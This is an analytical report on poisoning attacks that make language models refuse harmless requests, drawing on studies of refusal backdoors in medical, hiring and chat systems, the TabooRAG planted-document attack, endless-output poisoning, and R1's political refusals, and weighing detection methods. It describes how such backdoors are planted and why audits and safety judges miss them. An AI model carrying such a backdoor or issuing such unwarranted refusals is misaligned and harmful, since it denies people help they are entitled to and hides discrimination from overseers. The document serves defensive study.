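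The harms also need different measurements. Demographic parity difference, the gap in answer rates between two groups, measures discrimination but can miss denial of service and censorship. A model that refused every question would score zero, the best possible score. Al Mamun and colleagues also use this measure to compare questions about different subjects, such as men and women. A large gap for questions about the Democratic Party is evidence of censorship, since the model refuses those questions no matter who asks them.

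### How NIST's taxonomy classifies a selective refusal

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal. An attack on availability disrupts other users' timely and consistent access to a system's outputs or functions. An attack on integrity makes the system work against its intended purpose and produce output that suits the attacker. Poisoning a model so that it refuses harmless questions about one pump fits both definitions. Getting a model to comply with harmful requests belongs in a separate category, misuse enablement, which covers attempts to get around the restrictions set by a system's owner.

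The taxonomy's index of attacks supports classifying this attack under integrity. It lists data poisoning in general under both integrity and availability, but it lists targeted poisoning, which affects particular queries, and backdoor poisoning under integrity and not availability. The index may not be conclusive, though, because NIST's web page for Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice since June 2025 about an error on the page where the index begins.

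The taxonomy's examples involve malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page. Vassilev and colleagues count this as an attack on availability if the instructions block one capability, for instance by stating that a chatbot is not permitted to use its search tool, and as an attack on integrity if they make the model suppress certain sources of information. The pump assistant resembles the search example, since a prohibition that does not apply also stops it from doing something useful. It also resembles the integrity example if the attacker wants to keep people from learning about the pump.

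Classifying each case by its harm makes more sense. Denial of service is a loss of availability. Censorship and discrimination are better described as losses of integrity, because the service keeps running for most people while its output favours the attacker. The label matters because an operator who checks availability by whether the system responds would count every refusal as a success.

### Tests in medicine and general chat

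Al Mamun and colleagues also tested how induced refusals affect working applications. Their medical test used ChatDoctor, an open-source chatbot that gives health advice. Patients start by entering their name, age, gender and ethnicity in its interface, because some conditions and normal test results vary between ethnic groups.

The researchers poisoned an adapter for Llama-7B so that it would refuse questions from South Asian patients. They then trained the model for 50 epochs on 10,000 exchanges between doctors and patients, together with ordinary safety examples. To test it, they asked 100 medical questions as South Asian patients and the same 100 as patients of other ethnicities. With 1% of the earlier training data poisoned, the model refused 23% of the South Asian patients' questions and very few of the others.

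With only 100 questions, the margin of error on the 23% refusal rate is about eight percentage points. A patient who kept using the chatbot would probably have a higher than 23% chance of being refused at least once. If each question had an independent 23% chance of refusal, a patient who asked five would have a 73% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.77⁵). In practice, refusals probably cluster on certain kinds of question, so some patients would be refused often and others hardly at all.

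Refusal rates were higher in some ordinary chat tasks. Al Mamun and colleagues tested a poisoned Llama2-7B on nine kinds of task, including business, education, health and marketing. They took prompts from a public library, had GPT-4 write 100 more, and added a user profile to each. At a 1% poisoning rate, the highest refusal rate for the targeted ethnic group was 40%, and the gap from other groups was as much as 38 percentage points. The attack worked less well on the prompts that GPT-4 wrote.

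In both tests, the model could discriminate only because the application put the user's ethnicity in the prompt. If an application adds such details automatically to personalise its answers, a user could trigger a refusal without mentioning ethnicity. A corrupted policy citation could also work in the medical case. Because ethnicity can affect medical advice, a reasoning trace could treat any question accompanied by the user's ethnicity as a request for individual treatment advice, which is the same false step as in the pump example. Nobody has tested this.

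### How a refused summary becomes a rejected candidate

In hiring, the applicant harmed by a refusal may never see it. Al Mamun and colleagues built a screening system in which Llama2-13B summarised a CV against the selection criteria, then used the summary to decide whether the candidate suited the job. Developers can train models to leave harmful material out of summaries. The researchers misused this kind of training, using poisoned examples to make the model refuse to summarise the CVs of Stanford University graduates.

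Suppose a job requires a statistics degree and five years' experience, and a candidate's CV lists both. The screening system uses a model to summarise the CV, then scores the candidate from the summary. A normal summary mentions both qualifications, so the candidate scores well. A refusal mentions neither, so the system scores the candidate as if they had neither. A person who read the refusal would realise that the summary was missing, but the recruiter sees only an ordinary rejection.

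The researchers tested 100 CVs of Stanford graduates who suited the job, then changed only the university and tested them again. At a 1% poisoning rate, the system rejected 27% of the candidates when their CVs listed Stanford and 2% when they listed another university. The university's name therefore raised the rejection rate by about 25 percentage points. The paper gives the gap as roughly 27 points, which appears to leave out the 2%.

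Summarising was somewhat harder to poison than answering questions. With the same share of poisoned data, the refusal rate was about 1.5 times as high for answering questions. Stanford graduates are not an obviously disadvantaged group, but the mechanism does not depend on the university's prestige, and the same substitution could happen wherever a decision is based on a summary. A hospital that used summaries of medical records to decide which patients to see first could move someone down the list because the model had refused to summarise their record.

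### Endless output

An attacker who only wants to stop a model from being useful can also make it produce far too much text, as Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) did in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*. They had noticed that the length of a model's longest answers depends on the length of the longest answers in its fine-tuning data. For less than a dollar, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on ten examples, nine of them normal and one with an extremely long, repetitive answer.

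When asked to repeat something, both models then hit their limit of 16,384 tokens every time. When trained on ten clean examples instead, they averaged 489 and 584 tokens. The cost of generating text is roughly proportional to its length, so each of these requests would cost around 30 times as much. Quality scores on ordinary requests hardly changed.

Ten poisoned refusals barely affected GPT-4o in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, so resistance to one kind of poisoning does not guarantee resistance to another. The comparison is loose because Zhang and colleagues measured refusals across many kinds of request, while the attack by Gao and colleagues mainly affected requests for repetition. Their single poisoned example also made up 10% of the training set, which makes the result less remarkable than it sounds.

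Honest users rarely ask a model to repeat a word thousands of times, so the attacker would have to send most of these requests. Gao and colleagues therefore developed another version for attackers who publish a whole model. In this version, a trigger keeps the model from producing the marker that ends a response. The researchers also attacked agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The trigger made the agents repeat the same actions or get stuck in a loop.

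Endless output takes computing capacity away from everyone who shares the service. A refusal is short and takes little computing, so it affects only the person who asked. Refusal is therefore a poor way to shut down a whole service and is better suited to singling out a subject or a group.

### Planted documents

A planted document can cause refusals without any change to the model. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection for documents relevant to a question and passes them to the model with the question. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called TabooRAG, which adds one document to the collection for each question the attacker wants to block. The document presents the subject of the question as restricted, for instance by a protective court order, but gives the model no instructions. The model then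 refuses on what look like its own safety grounds.

The researchers tested nine models on 200 questions from each of three public collections. The table shows how often two of the models refused or failed to answer questions from one collection, Natural Questions. It leaves out questions that the models could not answer even without an attack.

| What the planted document contains | Llama-3-8B | GPT-5.2 |
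|---|---|---|
| A string of text optimised to cause refusals | 63.7% | 21.5% |
| An instruction to discuss something harmful instead | 74.8% | 5.6% |
| A false safety warning with an instruction to refuse | 40.8% | 25.0% |
| A made-up risk with no instruction (TabooRAG) | 61.6% | 76.3% |

GPT-5.2, the much newer model, resisted the cruder attacks better than Llama-3-8B but was more vulnerable to TabooRAG. The 25% refusal rate for the false warning understates its effect, because the search step found the document for only 36% of the questions. When GPT-5.2 received the warning, it refused roughly 69% of the time (25 ÷ 36). On another collection, where the search always found the warning, the model refused 87.7% of the time. Giving a reason that fits the question therefore seems to matter more than including an instruction in the document.

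However, instructions are easier to filter out. After the researchers screened new documents for hidden instructions, the false warning stopped working on GPT-5.2 in this test, while TabooRAG still blocked 73.1% of questions. Across all nine models and three collections, TabooRAG blocked an average of 62.1% of questions after screening, compared with 37.1% for the best competing attack in each case.

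These results are relevant to poisoned reasoning because in both cases the model applies a real safety criterion to a question that does not call for it. With TabooRAG, a document supplies the false facts, whereas the poisoned pump assistant would have to misclassify the question without one. The figures also count replies in which the model only said it could not answer, so some may reflect confusion about conflicting documents instead of caution.

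### What poisoned reasoning adds

An operator who finds a planted document can delete it, and the model should then answer normally. A refusal learned in training is harder to remove. Al Mamun and colleagues took a poisoned Llama2-7B and trained it further on 1,000 unrelated examples about cricket. After 150 epochs, it still refused 26% of questions about the Democratic Party, 27% of questions about men, 19% of questions from gamers and 20% of questions from lawyers. These rates are far below the roughly 90% in their main experiment, so further training helped but left a substantial bias. The medical chatbot's refusals also survived 50 epochs of training on medical conversations.

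Those models had learned from refusals without reasoning traces. Behaviour taught through traces might last longer, since the product recommendations that Chaudhari and colleagues planted this way hardly faded during three epochs of clean training. But their test was much shorter, and recommending a product differs from refusing to answer.

Poisoning a model also gives the attacker more control over who receives the refusals than planting documents does. A TabooRAG document blocks the question it was written for, and only if the search finds it. It usually affects everyone who asks that question, because the search depends on the wording and not on who is asking. Planted documents are therefore well suited to censorship but less so to discrimination. A poisoned model can refuse based on the subject, details about the user, or both. It can also refuse questions the attacker did not foresee.

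Written reasoning might extend that reach further, but it could also make the attack less precise by leading the model to apply the same rule to other brands.

### Severity compared with harmful compliance

Judged by the worst case, a single harmful answer is clearly a more serious failure than a single false refusal. If a model helps someone make a weapon, the victims may be people who have never used the model, and nobody can take the information back. A patient who gets no answer about pump tubing can still consult the manual, the clinic or other models.

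But harmful compliance hurts people only if a user asks for something dangerous and then acts on the answer. False refusals affect people who ask ordinary questions, and there are many more of them. The expected harm from refusals is roughly

*H* = *N* × *r* × *u* × *L*,

where *N* is the number of legitimate requests about the target, *r* is the share that the model refuses, *u* is the chance that the person cannot get the answer elsewhere in time, and *L* is the average loss when they cannot. For a public chatbot with many competitors, *u* is usually small, so developers have good reason to worry more about harmful compliance. In a clinic's assistant, where hardly anyone asks for help with a weapon, false refusals could easily do more harm in total.

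In the hiring system, *u* is close to 1. Rejected candidates do not know that a model declined to summarise their CVs, and they could not choose a different model if they did. At the measured rates, 1,000 suitable applicants from the targeted university would receive about 250 extra rejections. If several employers used the same screening product, the same people could be rejected each time they applied.

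Switching to another model also fails if both models were trained on the same poisoned data. Several developers could use the same altered public collection of reasoning traces. A patient who got the same refusal from two assistants, each citing a medical-safety rule, could reasonably conclude that the rule was real.

Models can fail in the same way even without shared data. Documents optimised only against Llama-3-8B blocked 83.3% of questions put to GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues attribute this to an overlap in what safety-trained models treat as risky. A patient who took the pump question to an unpoisoned model would probably still get an answer, because that model would not see a planted document. But if a developer asked a second model to review the first one's refusals, the second model might accept the same false reason.

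A temporary refusal can do harm when the work is urgent. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI security test broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the site's staff tried to use commercial models to reconstruct the attack. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), leading closed models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Kumari, in *Decoded*, reports that the safeguards repeatedly blocked the team's requests and slowed the analysis. No poisoning was involved, and some of the refusals may not count as over-refusal because they may have followed the developers' policies.

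The staff eventually solved the problem with GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with publicly available weights. They ran it on their own computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Few organisations could do the same at short notice. LeMagIT's *HugginFace montre comment les garde-fous des LLM nuisent à leur utilité* quotes Hugging Face's advice to have a capable model checked and ready on one's own infrastructure before an incident. Individual users, such as a patient whose pump alarm goes off at night, are unlikely to have one ready.

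## Whether induced refusal is harder to notice than harmful answers

False refusals usually do less damage than dangerous answers, but they can continue for longer if nobody notices them. The chance of noticing them depends on who is looking. Auditors run planned tests on a model, and users see only their own conversations. A business that builds a product on the model can see many customers' conversations but usually knows little about how the developer trained the model.

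### Why ordinary checks could miss it

Harm filters have nothing to flag in a refusal, and more elaborate judges may not flag one either. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges responses against written policies. One language model generates an argument that a response is dangerous, and a second generates a defence of it. A third then scores the response from 1 to 3 on both policy breaches and practical risk of harm, and a total of 3 or less counts as safe. Under these rules, the poisoned pump assistant's apology would presumably score 2, the lowest possible total, because it gives nobody the means to hurt anyone. Suleymanov and colleagues did not test the system on false refusals.

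Some safety tests treat refusal as success. In the jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the score is the share of attacks the model refused, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The card's main safety measure checks whether the model's responses and actions violate OpenAI's policies. An unnecessary refusal would normally pass that check, so OpenAI needs a separate measure of over-refusal.

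Developers also deliberately make models more cautious with some users. OpenAI trained Astra to apply stricter limits to users it has flagged as potentially high-risk and to people it believes are under 18. A reviewer who found that the pump assistant answered adults but not children might mistake this for a child-safety rule, even though Astra's stricter rules for teenagers cover subjects such as eating disorders and age-restricted goods. A reasoning trace that cited a real medical-safety rule would make this mistake more likely.

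Researchers who build tests for poisoned models can overlook refusal as well. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released about 800 backdoored models so that others could practise finding the triggers. The attacks aim to make a model comply with harmful requests, adopt a negative tone, label harmful messages as safe, or disparage a particular person. None aims to make a model refuse harmless requests, although BackdoorLLM and at least one other test suite do include that attack.

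The omission matters because Hughes and colleagues assume that the auditor already knows which behaviour to look for. Their most successful method inserts about 24,000 candidate words into test prompts, one at a time, and ranks the words by how often they produce that behaviour. An auditor could search for refusals the same way, using harmless prompts, but would first have to think of refusal as a possible attack. The auditor's word list would also have to include the trigger. Hughes and colleagues added the real trigger to their list, but an auditor might not think to include a brand of insulin pump.

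Hughes and colleagues also found that poisoned models could become easier to jailbreak in general. They suggest treating this as a warning sign even when the auditor cannot find the trigger. Induced refusal may not produce this warning sign, since the models Al Mamun and colleagues poisoned had safety scores comparable to those of unpoisoned models.

### How developers measure over-refusal

Developers test for over-refusal, but a narrow attack could change the refusal rate by less than the tests' margin of error. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless test requests (±0.09 percentage points), while its predecessor, Opus 4, refused 0.05% (±0.07). Rates have stayed low since then. Anthropic describes the over-refusal rate of Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, as among the lowest of any recent model.

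The choice of test requests matters even more than their number. For Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports very low over-refusal on prompts related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias and integrity. OpenAI mainly tests legitimate requests about sensitive or easily misunderstood topics. These choices make sense for finding accidental over-refusal, which mostly affects requests that resemble dangerous ones, but an attacker can choose a subject that resembles nothing dangerous. If a test set contains no questions about pump tubing, a model can refuse every such question without changing its score.

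Some targets would be easier to spot. Anthropic also tests for political even-handedness and election integrity, so refusals aimed at a political party might well show up there. Its tests of Mythos 5.1 as an agent checked that the model refused malicious requests and still helped with harmless security work. A model poisoned to refuse such harmless work might fail that check.

Developers can also break the overall rate down by subject. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on a later Anthropic card, reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, up from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic traced these refusals mainly to prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. However, this rise was already large enough to notice in the overall rate. The commentary also gives a rate of 0.13% for Opus 4.1, while that model's own card gives 0.08%,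 so a change of test or settings may be enough to move the rate by several hundredths of a percentage point.

OpenAI reports Astra's over-refusal in a chart that compares helpfulness on legitimate requests with safety on harmful ones. Astra did better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on both, but these results are averages and could hide refusals about a single product.

### A rare topic among ordinary requests

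Suppose that one in 10,000 requests to a general assistant concerns the targeted pump, and the poisoned model refuses 70% of them. The attack then raises the overall refusal rate by 0.007 percentage points (0.0001 × 0.7). The margin of error for Opus 4.1 was about 13 times that increase. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of requests, so cutting it to 0.007 points would take about 165 times as many requests.

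If *f* is the share of requests about the pump and *r* is the share of those that the model refuses, the chance of finding at least one targeted refusal among *n* randomly chosen requests is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *fr*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The table applies this formula to several checks. In direct questioning, every request is about the pump, so *f* is 1.

| Check | Chance of at least one targeted refusal |
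|---|---|
| 250 requests sampled from general traffic | 1.7% |
| 43,000 requests sampled from general traffic | 95% |
| 250 requests sampled from a clinic where 1 in 50 concerns the pump | 97% |
| 3 direct questions about the pump | 97% |
| 10 direct questions about the pump | More than 99.99% |
| 10 direct questions that lack a separate trigger the attack needs | Almost 0% |

Three questions on the right subject therefore work better than tens of thousands of random ones. An auditor who suspects nothing doesn't know which subject that is, and would have to try a huge number of products, people and groups. A clinic already knows which pumps its patients use, so it can ask about those.

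The formula treats refusals as independent, which makes direct questioning look slightly too reliable. If the model refuses questions about tubing but answers those about batteries, ten questions about batteries would reveal no refusals. The formula also gives only the chance that a refusal appears in the sample. A reviewer still has to recognise the refusal as wrong, and one who accepts the medical rule it cites will miss the error.

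Refusing a small share of requests can still affect many people. At 10 million requests a day, 1,000 would be about the pump, and the model would refuse 700 of them. If the attack also needed a trigger that appeared in 1% of those conversations, the model would refuse seven a day.

### Who runs into the behaviour

Those 700 daily refusals are the main reason to doubt that induced refusal is hard to notice. Honest users receive every one of them and can complain. A backdoor for harmful answers may never affect an honest user, because an ally of the poisoner can supply the trigger. If the trigger is a secret phrase, it may not appear in any of 10 million ordinary requests.

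An attacker who wants refusals cannot hide them as completely as harmful answers, because refusals do harm only when they reach people who wanted an answer. Those people would not type a secret phrase, so the trigger has to be something that occurs in ordinary conversations, such as a brand name, a patient's age or a hospital's template.

How noticeable an attack is therefore depends at least as much on its trigger as on whether it causes refusals or harmful answers. The table compares how three attacks appear to each observer.

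| Attack | Auditors | Users | Businesses using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses questions on a topic | Can find it by asking about the topic, but general tests may not include it | Meet it whenever they raise the topic, but may accept the reason given | Can find it in their records if customers often raise the topic |
| Refuses only when a topic and a separate trigger appear together | Need to test the right combination | Meet it only if their messages contain both | Can find it by comparing customers or sites |
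| Gives harmful answers after a secret phrase | Need to find the phrase, after which a filter can flag the answers | Almost never meet it | See it only if someone uses the phrase in their product |

Users' complaints might not be enough to expose the attack. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 0.08% of all requests for other reasons, and one affected user in 200 complains. The developer would receive about 40 complaints a day about ordinary false refusals and three or four about the pump. The pump complaints all involve the same brand, but somebody would have to group complaints by subject to notice the pattern. Many patients would complain to the clinic instead. In some products, such as the CV-screening system, the person harmed never sees the refusal, so they can't report it.

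Developers have a commercial reason to reduce over-refusal, because customers who can't get answers can switch to another model, as Hugging Face's staff did after the July 2026 break-in. But an attack that affects 0.007% of requests is unlikely to show up in a developer's revenue. The pump's manufacturer has much more to lose, and it would find the refusals within a few questions if it checked what popular assistants told patients about its products. A group of people with no organisation to run such checks would have less protection.

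### Political refusals in DeepSeek-R1

Two cases of blocked topics show how people notice such behaviour in practice. Neither involved any known poisoning.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Users and journalists soon found that it would not properly answer some political questions about China. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) cites a *Guardian* article from 28 January about R1's responses on Tiananmen Square and Taiwan. People did not need a sophisticated audit because they had a good idea of what to ask a Chinese model.

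In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) later measured how far R1's censorship extended. They collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, excluding any that at least one of three other models had flagged as unsafe or harmful. Most of the prompts came from Reddit and Twitter. In a separate test with 30 questions on each of 96 subjects, R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the subjects.

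Only 2.7% of the 10,030 responses were explicit refusals. In the rest, R1 gave a stock statement favourable to China instead of a real answer. An auditor searching for apologies would have missed almost all of the censorship, but a person reading the responses would almost certainly have noticed it. R1 also left its reasoning trace empty in these cases, although it normally writes one. A model with poisoned safety reasoning would give neither clue, because it would write a plausible trace and then a normal apology.

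When Naseh and colleagues translated the same prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. An audit in one language could therefore give a poor estimate of what users see in another.

R1 also refused ordinary work for certain groups, and this took longer to become public. CrowdStrike, a security company, found these refusals while studying the security of R1's code. Its researchers gave R1 and other models 50 coding tasks and varied the description of the customer, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. When the customer was Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, R1 refused to write the code 45% of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it.

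*DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups*, an OECD incident record dated 17 September 2025, includes these refusals. It appeared about eight months after R1's release, whereas the political questions had made the news within weeks. A programmer may have noticed the coding refusals earlier, but the delay suggests that refusals go unnoticed longer when the task is unremarkable. Questions about pump tubing are more like the coding tasks than the political questions. CrowdStrike also acknowledges that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate.

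Anyone who read R1's reasoning traces alongside its answers could see that its refusals contradicted its reasoning. When it refused requests involving Falun Gong, its trace still contained a detailed plan for doing the task, often with pieces of code. In one trace, the model considered that "Assisting them might be against policies," decided to concentrate on the technical work, planned it, and then replied that it could not assist. A corrupted policy citation in the trace would remove this contradiction by making the reasoning support the refusal.

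The same study suggests that some harmful answers are harder to notice than refusals. CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt named no customer or region. When R1 was told that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, it produced severe vulnerabilities 27.2% of the time. A researcher would need about 400 answers from each condition to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference of that size, and would also need a way to recognise the flaws. If each coding request for Falun Gong had an independent 45% chance of being refused, ten requests would have a 99.7% chance of producing at least one refusal.

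A customer who receives a refusal at least knows that the work is not done. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, R1 generated seriously flawed payment code along with a claim that it followed PayPal's best practices. Some harmful answers are therefore easier to notice than others. A filter can flag instructions for making a weapon, but code with a hidden flaw may pass the filter and look like good service to the customer.

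Businesses had mixed success in spotting R1's behaviour. Perplexity, an AI search company, found about 300 censored topics. According to Naseh and colleagues, Perplexity then retrained the model with 40,000 prompts in several languages and released the result as R1-1776. Perplexity had the skill to do this and access to R1's weights, while a clinic that bought a finished assistant would probably have neither.

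A business that tested only political questions could also have found little wrong with a model that treated some of its customers worse than others. Naseh and colleagues found that six smaller models distilled from R1 censored at most 0.3% of the political prompts. CrowdStrike tested one of the same models, based on Llama-70B, and reports that the biases in R1's coding largely carried over and were often more extreme. CrowdStrike does not give a separate refusal rate for that model.

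Naseh and colleagues also trained a model to censor in this way, and their results show how little ordinary benchmarks reveal about it. They added 30 censored examples about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the combined set. The model then censored 95.5% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. The table compares its benchmark scores with those of the same model trained without the censored examples.

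| Benchmark | No censored examples | 30 censored examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 41.9% | 43.4% |
| MATH 500 (mathematics problems) | 84.6% | 81.2% |

Two scores rose and one fell, so the benchmarks gave no clear sign of a problem. In another test, ten examples that all ended in the same refusal made the model censor 98.5% of the questions about Taiwan.

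The planted behaviour had side effects. The model also censored more questions on other Chinese political subjects, and it sometimes answered unrelated science questions without writing a reasoning trace. An auditor might notice the missing traces, but the censored training examples had empty traces, and examples with a full policy citation would probably not teach the model to skip its reasoning.

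### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late 2024, ChatGPT could not write certain people's names. The cause was a separate filter that stopped its output, rather than a refusal the model had learned, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). When a blocked name came up, ChatGPT showed an error message and ended the conversation, which was far more conspicuous than a polite refusal.

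Users did most of the work of finding the blocked names. Someone asked about the name "David Mayer" on Reddit on 26 November. Other people tried more names, and users and journalists soon had a list of six. OpenAI unblocked David Mayer within about a week but left the other names blocked.

At least one of those blocks was much older. In mid-2023, Ars Technica's journalists had run into the block on Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation. According to *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, an article on the technology blog Techdirt, a reader had reported the same thing in the blog's comments about a year and a half before the story spread. A man interviewed in a press report collected by the AI Incident Database had also noticed the problem "a while ago" without knowing the cause. The behaviour became widely known only when users began to compare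 their experiences with a more common name.

An official explanation can also make a mistake look intentional. OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. It later admitted that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake. Journalists had to ask OpenAI for an explanation, whereas a model trained on corrupted policy citations would generate a legitimate-sounding reason for every refusal. Users would see that reason only if the product displayed the reasoning trace or the model repeated the reason in its answer.

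Outsiders who knew about the blocks still disagreed about the cause. Ars Technica linked them to complaints about false statements ChatGPT had made about real people. Techdirt dismissed much of that explanation as speculation, and the Ars Technica reporter defended it in the comments. Patients who discovered that an assistant would not discuss one brand of pump might find it just as hard to tell whether the cause was an attack, a legal settlement, a deliberate policy or a software fault.

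Willison (2024) pointed out that the blocks affected only ChatGPT's consumer apps. Businesses whose software connected to OpenAI's models through its API would not have seen them. By contrast, if a clinic installs a poisoned adapter, only the clinic and its patients can run into the refusals, and the developer of the original model would find nothing wrong in its own tests.

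## Detecting and removing induced refusal

Developers can check the training data for false refusals before training, when they can remove one by just deleting the example. If poisoned examples get through, developers have to find the false refusals in the trained model and remove them without weakening the refusals they want.

### Checking the training data

A sensible first step is to record where each example came from and who has changed it. If one false refusal turns up, the developer can then recheck everything else from the same source, though the record doesn't prove that an example is sound. The record can also help the developer detect an altered copy. In the attack that Chaudhari and colleagues studied, the attacker edits traces in a reputable collection, so a developer with the original could find every edit by comparing the two files. This doesn't work if the attacker writes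 a new collection, because there is no original to compare it with.

Al Mamun and colleagues suggest checking refusal examples by hand, since a few hundred safety examples are enough to keep a model safe. At two minutes each, 300 short refusals would take ten hours. Reasoning traces are longer, and at ten minutes each, 1,000 of them would take one person about a month. The researchers consider this impractical at scale, but a reviewer looking for false refusals can skip every example that ends in a normal answer. The search should cover the whole training set, because an attacker could hide refusals about the pump among ordinary instructions.

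When a trace cites a policy, the reviewer can also check the citation against the full specification. For a rule that is real but misapplied, as in the insulin pump example, the reviewer would read the patient's question and the rule on individual treatment advice, then decide whether the question asks for such advice. Ideally, the reviewer would decide this before reading the trace, whose argument for refusing might be persuasive. A model could make the same decision if the developer gave it the question and the rule but not the trace.

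No known study has measured how many false refusals this check would catch. It would flag some sound examples, because good traces often cite rules loosely and reviewers disagree about borderline requests.

Some signs of poisoning appear only when a developer compares examples. Suppose a dataset contains 30 routine questions about insulin pumps, ten for each of three brands. All ten questions about one brand end in refusals, and none of the other 20 do. If refusals had nothing to do with brand, the chance of all ten falling on a single brand would be about one in 10 million. A developer could run the same comparison automatically for every product, person and group named in the data.

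Keeping the refusals narrow can make the poisoned training data easier to find. Al Mamun and colleagues paired refusals of questions about men with answers to the same questions about other genders. A search for nearly identical requests with opposite outcomes would find these pairs. It would also find the matched harmful and harmless requests that developers write to reduce over-refusal, but the poisoned pairs can be distinguished because only the named group changes, not what the user wants to do. Poisoning that targets groups such as gamers and lawyers is harder to find this way, because their questions may never name the group.

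### How automatic filters performed

Chaudhari and colleagues tested two automatic filters on 100 of their poisoned traces and 100 clean ones. The simpler filter removed traces with high perplexity. A threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned traces also removed 18% of the clean ones, so the filter was no better than chance.

The other filter used a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to score each trace for consistency from 1 to 10. The researchers told it to look for inconsistencies of any kind, because a developer would not know what an attacker had planted. In some traces, they had added the planted material after the original reasoning, and in others they had used a language model to blend it in. At a threshold that removed 14% of the clean traces, the filter removed 41% of the traces with added material but only 18% of the blended ones. At a threshold that removed 2% of the clean traces, it removed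 just 4% of the poisoned ones. These figures come from the harder case, in which the planted material and the original problem were both about chemistry.

In a dataset of 1,000 examples that included ten blended poisoned ones, filtering at the 14% threshold would discard about 139 clean examples to remove about two of the poisoned ones. Even this estimate may be too favourable, because the clean traces covered subjects such as physics, biology and crosswords, and the scores may partly reflect differences between subjects.

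Gemini checked the reasoning for odd turns, such as a textbook recommendation in the middle of a chemistry problem. The corrupted pump trace would probably score well because it stays on topic and its reasoning supports its conclusion. However, a false refusal is a wrong answer, unlike the final answers in this study's poisoned examples, which were all correct. A developer could therefore have a trusted model answer each question independently, then review any it answers where the dataset has a refusal.

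Al Mamun and colleagues tried to filter out poisoned examples by training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts an example. Earlier research had suggested that models learn ordinary tasks faster than poisoned ones, so poisoned examples should have a higher loss early in training. The team trained Llama-7B for six epochs on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, and discarded the half with the highest loss. This removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about what discarding half at random would remove. They suggest that the model had already learned to refuse, so the false refusals did not stand out.

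They also reject a filter that removes the examples a model forgets most during further training, arguing that induced refusals survive such training. This argument is weak because most of the refusals disappeared in their own test. The filter might therefore work, but they did not try it.

### Scanning the trained model

A business that installs someone else's adapter can examine only the adapter and the model's behaviour. PEFTGuard classifies an adapter as benign or malicious from its weights. Al Mamun and colleagues trained it further on adapters poisoned to cause refusals on other topics, then tested it on ten adapters with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 12%. It labelled all ten benign, although it flagged every adapter with other kinds of poison.

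Ten adapters is a small sample. A scanner that catches a quarter of poisoned adapters would still miss all ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). The adapters with the least poison may also have refused too rarely to leave much trace in the weights. But the scanner missed the heavily poisoned ones too, so a clean result from it would offer little reassurance.

Other detectors use the model's activations while it processes a prompt. Al Mamun and colleagues tested one that measured either how strongly neurons responded or how many were active. It was at least 98% accurate on prompts that triggered ordinary backdoors, but did very badly on a set of 100 normal prompts and 100 questions about the Democratic Party that a poisoned Llama2-7B refused. The last column of the table is a recalculation.

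| Measurement | Poisoning rate | Reported accuracy | F1 score | Likely true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of response | 2% | 9% | 0.161 | 53% |
| Strength of response | 10% | 13% | 0.228 | 56% |
| Number of active neurons | 2% | 5% | 0.094 | 52% |
| Number of active neurons | 10% | 8% | 0.136 | 49% |

The reported accuracies can't easily be taken literally, because guessing would be right half the time on a balanced test. The F1 scores suggest another explanation. F1 combines *R*, the share of refused prompts that the detector catches, with *P*, the share of its alarms that are correct:

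*F*1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

If the detector caught 9% of the refused prompts and raised no false alarms, its F1 score would be 0.165, close to the reported 0.161. About three false alarms would account for the difference. The reported "accuracy" is therefore probably the share of refused prompts caught, which would put the true accuracy close to 50%. The F1 scores would also fit a detector that flagged nearly every normal prompt and missed most of the refused ones. But reversing that detector's verdicts would make it about 91% accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the attack goes almost entirely undetected.

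The test was also difficult because Al Mamun and colleagues trained the detector on one target and tested it on another. Half of its 400 malicious training prompts were questions about men that the model refused, and the other half contained the trigger word "BadMagic". None concerned the Democratic Party. The detector did not transfer between topics, but one trained on the tested topic might do much better. Half of the benign training prompts came from safety data, which may also have taught the detector to treat the activations behind a refusal as normal.

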